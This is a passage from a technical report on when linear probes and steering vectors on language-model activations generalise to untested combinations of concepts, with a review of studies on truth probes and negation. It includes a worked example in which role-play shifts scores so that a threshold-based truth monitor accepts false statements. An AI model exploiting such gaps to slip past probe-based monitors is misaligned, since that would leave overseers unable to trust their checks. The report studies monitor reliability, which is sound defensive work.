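| AB | C | −1 | +1 |
| AC | B | +1 | −1 |
| BC | A | +1 | −1 |
| ABC | constant | +1 | −1 |

Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives the error:

2(β_ABC + β_AC + β_BC − β_AB)

For the harmful-request probe, the predicted score for harmful English requests framed as fiction is ½(2 + 2 − 2 + 2) = +2, but the true score is −1. The error of 3 is twice the interaction between fiction and language, which is 1.5.

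A tester who doesn't know the interactions may still have a limit on their size, perhaps from similar concepts that somebody has tested in full. If no interaction coefficient exceeds ε in either direction, the error is at most 4ε in the 2×2 table and 8ε in the half fraction. A predicted score of +2 is then sure to be positive if ε is below 0.5 in the 2×2 table, or below 0.25 in the half fraction. For any tested set and any weights, the error is

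Σ_S β_S · (weighted sum of the tested values of S − value of S at the target)

where S runs over the interactions left out of the model.

Another limit is easier to use when concepts have many values. If every score lies within δ of some additive formula, the error is at most δ times one plus the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. That gives 4δ for the 2×2 table and 3δ for the half fraction. The limit also depends on how the tested cells are linked. With four languages and four formats, suppose seven tested cells form a staircase between opposite corners of the grid. The hull contains the whole grid, but predicting the farthest untested cell takes all seven scores with alternating signs, and the error can reach 8δ. If the tested cells were instead the first row and first column, predicting any untested cell would take only three scores, and the limit would be 4δ.

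Large weights also magnify random error. When individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 and each tested combination has 100 texts, each combination's average score has a standard error of 0.2. The half fraction's prediction has the same standard error, because the squares of its four weights add up to 1. For the 2×2 table, the squares add up to 3, so the prediction's standard error is 0.2 × √3, or about 0.35.

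A probe's training data can cause a different kind of error. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) study trained linear readouts from fixed representations in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. They prove that, for two components, such a readout gives f₁ + f₂ on a new pair, with one term for each component, and adds a third term, f₁₂, that it has memorised for each pair it was trained on. If all three known cells of a 2×2 table were training cells, the prediction for the fourth therefore includes memorised amounts that the true score lacks. Using fresh texts from the same cells does not help, because the memorised term belongs to the combination. The result may apply to linear probes, which are also readouts from fixed activations, although real activations need not meet the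 similarity condition.

### Scores and contrasts

Some claims require only a contrast, which is the difference between two scores. The row for a contrast is the difference between the two scores' rows, and the same criterion applies to it. Anything that shifts both scores equally cancels out, so a result can cover a contrast without covering either score.

The truth probe, for example, was not tested on Finnish, so we don't know whether Finnish text raises or lowers its score in general. The result therefore doesn't cover the score of any Finnish statement. Under the additive model, however, the gap between the scores of true and false statements is the same in every language, so the result does cover that gap in Finnish.

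Whether a user needs a claim about the score or about the contrast depends on how they use the probe. A monitor with a fixed threshold depends on the score. Suppose true statements average +3 and false ones −3, and role-play adds 4 to everything. The averages become +7 and +1, so the gap is still 6, but a monitor that labels every positive score true now accepts most of the false statements. An AUROC calculated on role-play alone would not change, because all the texts it compares have shifted by the same amount. The same distinction applies to steering if we treat the vector as a concept with the values "off" and "on". "This vector makes the model more sycophantic" is a claim about a contrast, while "With this vector, the model stays below our limit for sycophancy" is a claim about a score.

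The gap between two scores can also be covered under a weaker assumption than the scores themselves need. One such assumption allows the truth probe's score to include every two-way interaction between truth (T), language (L) and negation (N). If Spanish and negated are coded as +1, and English and affirmative as −1, the product (1 + L)(1 + N) is zero on all six tested rows and 4 on both kinds of negated Spanish statement. Adding any multiple of this product leaves the tested scores unchanged, so neither negated Spanish score is covered. But it changes the scores of true and false statements equally, so the gap between them is covered. That gap equals the gap for affirmative Spanish plus the gap for negated English minus the gap for affirmative English. With scores of +2 and −2 for affirmative Spanish, the predicted gap is 4 − 2 − 6 = −4. The error is −8β_TLN, where β_TLN is the coefficient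 of the three-way interaction, so only that interaction could make the prediction wrong.

### Three verdicts

A tester can run the criterion twice, first with main effects only and then with all two-way interactions added. An untested score or contrast that passes both times is **covered if only pairwise interactions exist**. One that passes only the first time is **covered if additive**. Any other is **not covered**.

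| Claim about the truth probe | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Gap between true and false negated Spanish statements | covered if only pairwise interactions exist |
| Score of true negated Spanish statements | covered if additive |
| Gap between true and false affirmative Finnish statements | covered if additive |
| Score of true affirmative Finnish statements | not covered |
| Score of true English statements in a role-play | not covered |

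The verdict "covered if additive" can assume more than a prediction needs. The prediction of −2 for true negated Spanish statements used three scores that all belong to true statements, so interactions of truth with language or with negation cancel. Only the interaction of language with negation (LN) and the three-way interaction (TLN) have to be absent. The English scores already show a large interaction between truth and negation, which violates additivity but doesn't affect this prediction. A tester who ignored that interaction and fitted main effects to all six rows by least squares would predict +1.33 and conclude that the probe works on negated Spanish. A verdict should therefore come with its weights and a list of the interactions they don't cancel.

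Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, prove a version of the criterion that allows interactions. Their models describe how combinations of attributes change the distribution of data. If two models agree on the observed combinations, they also agree on every combination whose row, including any interaction columns, lies in the affine hull of the observed rows. The paper also shows which observations suffice when each concept is either present or absent. If only pairwise interactions exist, it is enough to observe a baseline with every concept absent, each concept alone, and each pair together. With ten concepts, that is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 of the 1,024 combinations, and with twenty it is 211 of 1,048,576.

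The same 56 cells determine every score in the table, but the estimates of some scores are very imprecise. To predict the score with all ten concepts present, the tester adds up the 45 scores for pairs, subtracts 8 times each of the ten single scores and adds 36 times the baseline. These weights make the prediction's standard error about 44.5 times that of a single cell. With 100 texts for each cell and the spread assumed earlier, the 95% interval would be about ±17, which is useless for a probe whose scores run from −3 to +3.

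Counting the observed combinations is a quick first check. *Balancing Weights for Causal Inference in Observational Factorial Studies* (2023) notes that data can identify all the non-negligible effects only if there are at least as many observed combinations as effects. But meeting that minimum doesn't guarantee that a result covers the untested combinations. *Parameter Redundancy and the Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimates in Log-linear Models* (2019) gives the example of a table of counts for three variables with three values each. Nineteen of the 27 cells contain data, and the model, which allows all pairwise interactions, has exactly 19 parameters. Yet only 21 cell averages can be estimated, so the data can fill in only two of the eight empty cells.

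Which untested combinations a dataset covers can depend on the form of the model fitted to it. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) predicts the effects of combinations, such as pairs of drugs, from data in which only one input is active at a time. Such data ordinarily contains no information about interactions. The paper assumes that random variation enters inside the interaction term, as in y = g(x₁ + x₂ + noise), and that more noise always moves the outcome in the same direction. The noise then carries the sum into the range that a combination of inputs would reach, so the spread of the outcomes reveals the shape of g. Applying this method to a probe would require keeping every text's score, because averaging the scores for each combination discards the spread. Nobody has shown that probe scores vary as the method assumes.

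### How much a random sample covers

When a tested set is neither a regular fraction nor chosen by the tester, its size gives some guidance. Mahajan and colleagues consider m concepts with d values each and draw combinations uniformly at random. They prove that for large enough d,

2c(md + d log d)

draws put all dᵐ combinations in the hull with probability above 1 − 1/c. Take ten concepts with four values each and c = 10, for a probability above 90%. The formula gives 20 × (40 + 4 × 1.386), or about 911 draws, out of 1,048,576 combinations. Four may not count as a large d, but a version in their appendix drops that condition and gives about 991.

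The minimum is m(d − 1) + 1 = 31 combinations, one for the constant and three for each concept. A baseline combination plus every combination that differs from it in one concept would be enough. Much of the gap between 31 and 991 comes from the method of proof. The appendix shows that the average number of draws needed is at most about 99, and the proof then multiplies this by ten to reach 90% certainty. In simulations with seven to nine two-valued concepts and perfectly additive data, the paper's classifier stayed within ten percentage points of its full-data accuracy when trained on 10% of the combinations.

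Both figures depend on additivity and uniform draws. Chat logs are not drawn uniformly, so a million conversations may contain fewer distinct combinations than 99 uniform draws. The theorem also doesn't limit the size of the weights, which can be large when the sample barely reaches the full hull.

### A test on text with one group missing

Mahajan and colleagues also tried their method on real data, including MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. A classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). Negation words are more common in contradictions, so a classifier can learn to rely on them. The three labels, with or without negation words, make six groups. The researchers removed one group at a time from the training and validation data, trained a classifier, tested it on all six groups, and recorded its accuracy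 on the group where it was least accurate.

| Group withheld | Ordinary training | Compositional Risk Minimization |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.0% | 74.7% |
| one (average of the six cases) | 7.5% | 58.7% |
| neutral pairs without negation words | 0.7% | 31.0% |

Their method trains a classifier to predict the label and the presence of negation words together, with a separate term for each and an offset for each group. The missing group has no offset, so they calculate one by averaging over the training texts. If they use only the offsets from training, the 58.7% falls to 30.4%. On CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments that mention different demographic groups, the gain was smaller, from 55.9% to 67.9%.

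Any five of the six MultiNLI groups are linked, so the sixth is always in the hull. Under the theory, accuracy should not fall at all if the data is additive, training is perfect and the group frequencies in the test are known. It fell from 74.7% to 58.7%, and the experiment does not show which condition failed. Additivity also explains only part of the improvement over ordinary training, because two existing methods that adjust for group sizes reached 54.3% and 55.0%. Those methods reached only about 20%, much worse than the new method, when the missing group was neutral pairs without negation words.

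These results are for fine-tuned classifiers. The researchers retrained all of BERT, a small language model from 2018, so its internal representation could adapt to the additive form, whereas training a probe leaves the model's activations unchanged.

Mahajan and colleagues also assume that the logarithm of a text's probability density, given its concepts, is a sum of one term per concept and a normalising constant, which is different from assuming that a probe's average scores add up. The average scores may not add up even when the log-density does. Suppose a score is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 when two concepts are both absent, and each concept adds −(x − 1)²/2 to the log-density when present. The mean is 1/2 with one concept present, so additive means would give 1 with both, but the true mean is 2/3. Mahajan and colleagues separately show that any function that is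 itself a sum of one term per concept can be extended to the whole hull, and this is the result that applies to probe scores.

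## Checking whether concepts add up

Many of the predictions in the previous section hold only if concepts add up. If two concepts add up, the scores for any three of their four combinations predict the fourth, so a tester can check any pair for which someone has measured all four. As before, the probe scores are invented unless the text names the study they come from.

### The double difference

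Take two concepts A and B and hold everything else fixed. The double difference is

D = score(+,+) − score(+,−) − score(−,+) + score(−,−)

D is the contrast for A when B is +1, minus the contrast for A when B is −1. It is zero when the two concepts add up. The truth probe's contrast between true and false was 6 for affirmative statements and −2 for negated ones, so D = 8. D equals 4β_AB, which is the size of the error found earlier when predicting one cell from the other three.

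Published interactions are not all reported on the same scale. Gijsen, Seiler and Ritter (2026) report D itself in *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions*, while Wu reports half of D. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of small language models trained with five ingredients switched on or off, also reports half of D. Its largest average interaction was about 0.012 nats (the unit of the models' prediction loss), so switching one ingredient on changes the benefit of the other by about 0.024 nats.

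A linear probe's score is s = w·x + b, so the double difference of its average scores equals the dot product of w with the double difference of the average activations. An interaction inside the model therefore affects these average scores only to the extent that it points along w. If the average activations add up, so do the average scores of every linear probe on them. But two concepts can interact strongly in the model and still add up for a particular probe, because their interaction can be orthogonal to w.

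Ten two-valued concepts form 45 pairs, and each pair has 256 blocks of four cells, with one block for each setting of the other eight concepts. Comparing blocks for the same pair reveals three-way interactions. For example, if truth and negation had a double difference of 8 in English and 2 in Spanish, language would be changing how truth and negation combine.

The block a tester most needs is always incomplete. To predict the score of true negated Spanish statements, the tester has to assume that language and negation don't interact. The six tested rows contain a complete block for truth and negation (in English) and another for truth and language (in affirmative statements), but none for language and negation. Both available tests could therefore come out at zero even if language and negation do interact. The tester could measure all the combinations in French and calculate the double difference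 between English and French, but would then have to assume that Spanish behaves like French.

### Choosing the scale

Whether the effects of two concepts add up depends on the units of the score. For example, concept A can add 2 to the log-odds whether or not concept B is present, yet raise the probability by different amounts in the two cases.

| | Log-odds without A | Log-odds with A | Probability without A | Probability with A |
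|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without B | −4 | −2 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| With B | −1 | +1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The double difference is zero in log-odds but 0.36 in probability, because the shift of 2 raises the probability by 0.10 without B and by 0.46 with B. The choice of scale can change whether a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 flags a text. If a tester has measured every cell except the last, adding up probabilities gives a prediction of 0.27 + 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.37, so the monitor would not flag the text. Adding up log-odds gives +1, a probability of about 0.73, so the monitor would flag it.

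Log-odds are the natural scale to try first for a linear probe, because the probe's score is a sum over activations, whereas probabilities are compressed near 0 and 1. Pharmacologists also have to choose a scale when they study pairs of drugs. Suppose two drugs each stop half of a yeast culture's growth. Adding the effects predicts that together they stop all of it, but if the drugs act independently, the second halves the growth left by the first, and together they stop 75%. Gijsen and colleagues therefore measure drug interactions as departures from the prediction for independent drugs. The effects of independent drugs add up when measured by the logarithm of the remaining growth.

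A tester should choose the scale before looking at the results, because trying several until the double difference disappears would make almost any mild interaction look harmless. Some interactions, however, can't be removed by rescaling. For example, the truth probe gives true statements higher scores than false ones when the statements are affirmative, but lower scores when they are negated. Additivity would require truth to change the score in the same direction in both cases, and any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores also preserves the reversal.

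Percentages of texts flagged can conceal differences in a probe's scores. In Devbunova's four cells, purpose and layout had a double difference of only 4.3 percentage points, but the probe flagged 0.0% of free-form prompts of either purpose. The scores of those two groups could differ considerably below the threshold, so the percentages can't show whether purpose and layout add up in the score.

### How many texts the test needs

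Suppose, as before, that individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 and each combination has 100 texts, so each average has a standard error of 0.2. The double difference combines four such averages, so its standard error is √(4 × 0.2²) = 0.4, and its 95% interval is about ±0.8. The average contrast for one concept, estimated from the same 400 texts, has a standard error of 0.2. To estimate the double difference that precisely, the tester would need four times as many texts, or 400 per combination.

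An estimate near zero is thus weak evidence that concepts add up. A better test is to decide in advance how large a double difference would be harmless, and to accept additivity only if the whole interval falls within that limit. With a limit of 1 in either direction, perfectly additive concepts would pass this test only 41% of the time with 100 texts per combination, but 99.8% of the time with 400.

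*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* treats interactions of up to 0.02 nats as practically unimportant. The largest one it measured was 0.0122 nats, or about 0.017 after allowing for random variation between training runs. Six of the average pairwise interactions exceeded the allowance for random variation, so they were small but probably not zero. The experiment tested only some of the possible combinations, and its design can't separate each pairwise interaction from a three-way one, so the paper's reading of these numbers assumes that three-way interactions are negligible.

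Testing many pairs creates false alarms. If none of 45 pairs interact, about two of the 95% intervals will still exclude zero by chance. Ignoring double differences smaller than about 1.3 (3.26 standard errors) keeps the chance of any false alarm near 5%.

The test needs fewer texts if they are matched. A tester can write each statement in all four versions and calculate its double difference, which cancels out whatever makes one topic score higher than another. If the scores of any two versions of a statement correlate at 0.75, matching reduces the standard error with 100 statements from 0.4 to 0.2.

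### Withholding whole combinations

Double differences check one block at a time. To check a larger table, the tester sets aside all the texts for one combination, predicts its average score from the others, and compares the prediction with the measured average. The prediction is arbitrary unless the remaining cells cover that combination. Repeating this for each combination gives a list of prediction errors.

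Holding back individual texts instead would not test additivity, because the data would still include other texts with the same combination. Fitting an additive formula to the complete table and checking the remaining error is not enough either, because the fit adjusts to the cells that don't add up. In a 2×2 table, such a fit leaves an error of only D/4 in each cell, while the error for a withheld cell is D.

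The largest prediction error matters as much as the average. Suppose a probe scores true statements +3 and false ones −3 in eight formats, except that true statements in the eighth format score −1. An additive formula fitted to all sixteen combinations of format and truth value explains 95% of the variation in the scores. When the tester predicts each combination from a formula fitted to the other fifteen, the average error is 1.0, which is small compared with the usual gap of 6 between true and false. But the error is 4 for both combinations in the eighth format, where the probe labels true statements as false.

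*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes a summary of this kind for sparse autoencoders. The method keeps some of an autoencoder's features and removes others, measures how the model responds, and calculates the share of variance in the responses that the best sum of single-feature effects does not explain. The invented probe would score about 0.05 on this measure, which does not seem worrying.

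A prediction can look accurate overall and still get the interaction between two conditions wrong. If e is the error in each predicted average, the error in the predicted double difference, which measures the interaction, is e(+,+) − e(+,−) − e(−,+) + e(−,−), and these four errors need not cancel. Gijsen and colleagues document this problem in models that generate scientific data. Their models learned the separate effects of two conditions long before the interaction, and they also produced interactions when the simulator that supplied the training data had none.

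The additive prediction is useful even for a combination that nobody has measured. Gao (2026), in *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?*, studies models that predict what happens to a cell when a researcher alters two genes. Gao subtracts the sum of the two measured single-gene effects from the model's prediction and averages the absolute difference over all genes. A large average difference means that the prediction relies heavily on an interaction the model has inferred. For the GEARS network, this difference identified the worst tenth of predictions with an AUROC of 0.996. On one dataset, the plain sum was at least as accurate as GEARS in all 75 comparisons, even though interactions accounted for 68% of the total effect, because those interactions were hard to predict. The difference was much worse at identifying failures when Gao judged predictions only on the 20 most affected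 genes, with its AUROC falling from 0.990 to 0.619.

A tester who fits a complicated formula to probe scores, or asks a language model to guess the missing ones, could also subtract the additive prediction from each guess. A large difference is a reason to measure that combination.

### What image models show

If a model's activations were already additive, a tester could rely on testing far fewer combinations. Most of the direct evidence comes from vision. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) calls a representation linearly factored when the vector for each combination is the sum of one vector per concept value, such as "red" plus "square". For two concepts with n values each, the paper proves that seeing two combinations per value is enough to learn a linear classifier that is right on all the others. The proof also requires nearly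 all the concept vectors to be independent, which is impossible when there are too many values for the number of dimensions in the space.

The tested combinations also have to link all the values into one group. With four values per concept, testing two separate 2×2 blocks would include each value in two combinations but leave half the grid outside the affine hull.

The proof concerns how much data the classifier needs once the representation is additive. Training a network to build such a representation takes far more data. Uselis and colleagues trained image networks from scratch on some of the combinations in a grid and tested them on the rest. When each concept had three values and each value appeared in two training combinations, the networks were nearly perfect on familiar combinations, but their accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell by about 78 percentage points when the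 digits appeared in colours they hadn't been paired with in training. In a similar test with one combination per value, training on up to four times as many images of the same combinations left most of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar combinations. Training on more varied combinations did help, and the networks went through three stages.

| Share of combinations in training | Can a probe read each concept? | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
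|---|---|---|
| up to 10% | poorly (below 80%) | chance |
| 25–75% | yes (100%) | 60–80% |
| 75–100% | yes, and the representation is nearly additive (R² above 0.8) | above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle stage, a probe trained on every combination could read each concept perfectly, but the representation was not yet additive and the network's own classifier still failed on many new combinations. Accuracy alone is therefore not a good reason to trust a probe. If anything, the networks would do worse on new combinations than these results suggest, because the researchers used the test combinations to choose the best version of each network.

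Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, examine whether success on new combinations requires additivity. They consider linear classifiers trained on different permitted selections of combinations, and assume that every classifier labels the whole grid correctly and that all of them give identical probabilities. For two-valued concepts and standard training, they prove that the representation must then be additive, with the directions for different concepts at right angles. The assumption of identical probabilities is strong, and a single probe can label every combination correctly without additivity, as long as the interactions are too small to push any score across the threshold.

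They also measured how close existing models come to additivity. Across the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families of image models, a sum of concept vectors explained 40% to 60% of the variation in the part of the representation that the probes use, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. When probes were trained on 10% of the combinations and tested on unseen combinations, the models closer to additivity were more accurate on all three datasets. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that additivity caused the accuracy. The method averages over every combination that contains a given value, so a tester needs examples of every combination to use it, perhaps for a few concepts at a time.

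An accurate linear probe isn't enough to infer an additive representation. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show that a large enough set of random features also allows accurate linear probes. They generated cartoon scenes with four people and two animals in known positions and passed them through DINOv3, a pretrained image model. Their forward R² is the share of variation in the positions that a linear probe recovers from the activations. Their reverse R² is the share of variation in the activations that a linear formula in the positions explains.

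| DINOv3 network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| pretrained | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| random weights | 0.33, or 0.66 with a tuned probe | 0.02 |

A probe on an untrained network recovered up to two thirds of the variation in the positions. In a simpler simulation with two hidden quantities, random networks about 100 units wide already reached a forward R² near 1, as trained networks did, but the reverse R² of wide random networks stayed near 0.2.

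The pretrained network could have a low reverse figure even if positions do not interact. Twelve position variables can explain at most about 61% of the activations' variation in one of the two drawing styles, and the network also has to represent colours, shapes and everything else in the scene. The measure is also stricter than additivity, because it requires each position to have a linear effect, while an additive representation can follow any curve as one position changes. Kutluozen and colleagues have therefore shown that forward accuracy is poor evidence of simple structure, but testing for interactions still requires calculating double differences.

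The proofs in these papers concern vectors and linear classifiers, so they apply to a language model's activations whenever their assumptions hold. The measured percentages don't apply to language models. Changing an object's colour in a picture doesn't change its shape, but adding "not" to a sentence reverses whether it is true. A language model may therefore be more likely than an image model to represent a combination as something other than the sum of its concepts.

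### What language models show

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, looked for such departures in six language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They took English words that serve as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk", and averaged the activations for each word in each role. They then split each average into a part for the word, a part for the role and a remainder, which is the interaction. Random variation between sentences would inflate the measured size of the remainder, because squaring an estimate also squares its noise. So they estimated the remainder separately from two halves of the data and multiplied the two estimates, which lets unrelated noise average out.

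In the deepest layer, the interaction made up 10% to 24% of the variation between these averages, while the shared difference between nouns and verbs made up 4% to 8%. For the distinction between subjects and objects, the interaction made up 5% to 9%. It was almost absent at the input and grew through the layers. After the researchers removed the shared noun–verb direction, separate probes for each word still told its noun uses from its verb uses with 94% accuracy in the largest Pythia model. So even for a basic grammatical concept, much of the change is specific to the word. For part of speech, only 11% to 24% of the interaction lay in the space spanned by the word and role components, so a probe that reads only the shared direction would pick up at most that much of it.

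Small interactions can also come from the network itself. Houghton and colleagues trained small nonlinear networks on artificial languages, some of them purely additive. They detected an interaction in the network's activations in 45% of the runs without a built-in one, compared with the 5% they would expect from noise. At the widest setting, the interaction's median share was about 0.6%. A tester should therefore expect double differences that are not exactly zero, which is another reason to compare them with a tolerance.

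Sometimes an interaction disappears when the tester chooses a different concept. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave language models facts such as "Alice eats the apple" and "Bob eats the pear", then changed the question from what Alice eats to what Bob eats. This moved the activations in a consistent direction. When Zhou reversed the order of the facts, the same change of question moved them in almost the opposite direction, with cosine similarities of −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85 in three models. If the two concepts are "person asked about" and "order of the facts", nearly all of the effect is an interaction. But multiplying the codes for these concepts gives another simple concept, whether the question concerns the first or the second fact. Zhou uses it to model the activation as one term for the text plus one for the position of the relevant fact. With four facts, the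 position term explained 66%, 29% and 49% of the variation between questions on new texts in Qwen, Gemma and Llama, while a term for the person explained none.

For steering, the relevant sums are of effects on behaviour, and Mueller and colleagues report roughly additive ones in their tests.

### Whether complex interactions are small

A tester can't check every three-way and four-way interaction, so most designs rely on effect hierarchy, the statisticians' rule that such interactions are usually small. Li (2006), in *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*, examined the rule in 113 data sets from published factorial experiments, many of them in engineering, and measured how often main effects and interactions of each order are large enough to matter. Most of the two-way interactions that matter are synergistic, meaning that when an engineer sets two factors to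 raise the output, the interaction raises it further, and when the engineer sets them to lower it, the interaction counteracts the decrease.

Factors that multiply would produce this pattern. If each of two factors doubles an output of 1, the output is 2 with either factor alone and 4 with both. An additive prediction for both is 3, which is too low. On a logarithmic scale, the interaction disappears. If probe scores behaved the same way, which nobody has shown, additive predictions would tend to err in a known direction.

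The rule may not carry over from factories to text, for three reasons. An engineer usually varies temperature or pressure moderately around a process that already works, and over a small range most smooth functions are close to a sum of simple terms. Switching from English to Spanish, or from a plain statement to a negated one, is not a small change. Engineers also choose factors they expect to matter, whereas a tester's list includes many concepts that should have no effect alone but could still change the probe's output for truth or harm in combination. Finally, the size of an interaction depends on which concepts are on the list, as Zhou's example shows.

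Experiments on language models give the rule some indirect support. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) hides different sets of words in one input and records how the model's output changes. It describes the output with the same products of +1 and −1 codes used here for concepts, but each code shows whether a word is visible. About 200 coefficients were enough to describe the output well, even for film reviews of several hundred words. On average across the largest interactions, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one word were also among the largest. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), which used 20 prompts for each of twelve model-dataset pairs, likewise finds that most possible interactions between parts of a prompt are negligible.

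In these studies, a model's response to one particular text depended on relatively few groups of words. This does not show that language, negation and role-play rarely interact across thousands of texts, because changing any of these concepts replaces or rearranges many words at once. Even for single texts, main effects were not enough. As Butler and colleagues collected more data, additive fits stopped improving while fits with interactions kept improving.

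The rule is therefore best treated as a hypothesis, which a tester can check on a few triples of concepts. The tester computes the double difference for one pair at each value of the third concept, then subtracts one from the other. With 100 texts in each of the eight cells and the same spread as before, the standard error of this triple difference is 0.4 × √2, or about 0.57. For truth, negation and language, the triple difference equals the size of the error in the predicted gap between true and false negated Spanish statements. The predicted gap was −4, so the triple difference would have to exceed seven standard errors for the actual gap to have the opposite sign.

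## How probes and sparse autoencoders fare on new combinations

Since at least 2023, researchers have tested real truth probes, similar to the invented one in the earlier sections, on negated statements. Most of the documented failures follow the alias algebra, and researchers have usually fixed them by adding the missing combinations to the training data. Superposition can cause a different kind of failure, which shows up on new combinations and which no linear probe can fix.

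### Truth probes and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an earlier set of truth probes on Meta's LLaMA 30B. The probes were small neural networks rather than linear classifiers. The researchers trained them on affirmative statements about animals, cities, inventions and other subjects, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training data. They then negated some of the test statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the statements were true, so guessing would score 50%. The ranges below cover three layers.

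| Subject | Affirmative statements | Negated, no negations in training | Negated, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

With only affirmative statements in training, polarity (P) is constant, so truth (T) is aliased with the interaction TP. Here TP indicates whether the city and country belong together, regardless of what the sentence asserts about them. It is +1 for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan". A probe that detects only this association classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. Accuracies of 37% to 56% suggest a mixture of truth and association, although a shift in the scores of all negated statements would also pull accuracy towards 50%.

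The last column is only weak evidence against adding negations to the training data, because just 550 were added to about 16,000 affirmative statements. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably not found a representation of truth at all, but negations made up only 3% of the data, which is not much to learn from. In a linear fit with one coefficient for truth, the interaction TP enters that coefficient with a weight equal to the average of P, which is still about 0.93 with the negations included. This figure is only a rough guide, because neural networks can in principle treat the two polarities separately.

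In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) examined LLaMA-2-13B's activations on statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and their negations. In early layers, the direction from false to true for the negated statements was opposite to the direction for the affirmative ones. The two directions were at right angles further on, and they lined up in later layers.

A short calculation connects this to the failing probes. Let the average activation contain a term t·T for truth and a term q·TP for its interaction with polarity, where t and q are vectors. Going from false to true changes the activation by 2(t + q) for affirmative statements and by 2(t − q) for negated ones. The dot product of t + q and t − q is

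|t|² − |q|²

so the two directions are at right angles when t and q have equal length, and point in broadly opposite directions when q is longer. A difference-in-means probe trained on affirmative statements has weights along t + q. Its contrast on negated statements is therefore proportional to |t|² − |q|², which is negative in the early layers, near zero where the directions are at right angles, and positive later.

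Training on both polarities in equal numbers changes the probe's direction to 2t, because q cancels in the average of 2(t + q) and 2(t − q). The new probe gives true statements a higher average score than false ones in both polarities as long as |t·q| is smaller than |t|².

Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated city statements to the training data improved probe accuracy on other datasets. Most of the gain was on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'". The training data had no statements about Spanish vocabulary, negated or not. The contrast between true and false still carried over to these statements, as we would expect if a statement's topic barely interacts with its truth and negation.

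They also tested whether adding the probe's direction to the activations of false statements would make the model label them true. On a scale where 1 is full success, the effect rose from 0.77 to 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model, and from 0.58 to 0.81 in the 70-billion one, when the difference-in-means direction was computed from statements of both polarities instead of one. A more accurate probe does not always have a larger effect on the model's behaviour, however. Training on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements instead of one kind made the probes more accurate but lowered the effect in the 13-billion model from 0.71 to 0.26.

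In TP, truth is confounded with text likelihood as well as with association. True affirmative statements tend to be likely text, while true negated ones tend to be unlikely, since the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. For the city statements, the correlation between truth and log-probability was 0.85 without negation and −0.63 with it. Adding negated statements to the training data removes this confound too.

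Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), built a detector from both vectors, which they call the general and the polarity-sensitive truth direction. They report 94% accuracy on simple true and false statements, and 95% on lies that a model told in more realistic conversations, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression on those lies. A reader of the online summary asked whether the general direction might itself be a mixture that would fail on French text, for example. The reply conceded that nobody can check every such shift. In this report's terms, a direction found in English is still aliased with the interaction of truth and language, even if its training data carefully balances negation.

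### The layer and the model matter too

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) later traced the reversal to the early layers. Probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, however, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 on negated facts, meaning they ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. In the middle layers they ranked negated facts well. A researcher who chose the earliest layer with near-perfect accuracy on affirmative facts would therefore have picked one of the worst layers for negated facts.

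Probing a deeper layer is not always enough. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, two thirds of the way through the network. In the base versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions, a probe trained on simple statements scored false negated statements higher than true ones on average, by 1.28 standard deviations in OLMo 2 and 1.43 in Apertus. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, those gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16. Probes trained to detect truth on the negated statements reached an AUROC of 1, so a linear probe could recover the information.

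The models' own answers showed a similar weakness. The base Apertus model tended to judge true negated statements false, with a gap of −0.88, while OLMo 2's gap was in the right direction but weak, at 0.80. Perhaps both models answered by association, as the misdirected probe did, but the paper did not compare the answers with the probe item by item. Supervised fine-tuning fixed both models' answers. Since two versions of a model can respond differently to the same statements, the model version belongs on a tester's list of concepts.

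*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that success on negated statements depends more on the model than on the kind of probe, and tests Llama models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Marks and Tegmark's comparisons are consistent with this. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", while in the 70-billion one they separated in a common direction. But the 2025 paper sets a low threshold for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5. A probe with an AUROC of 0.6 would pass even though it ranks a false statement above a true one 40% of the time.

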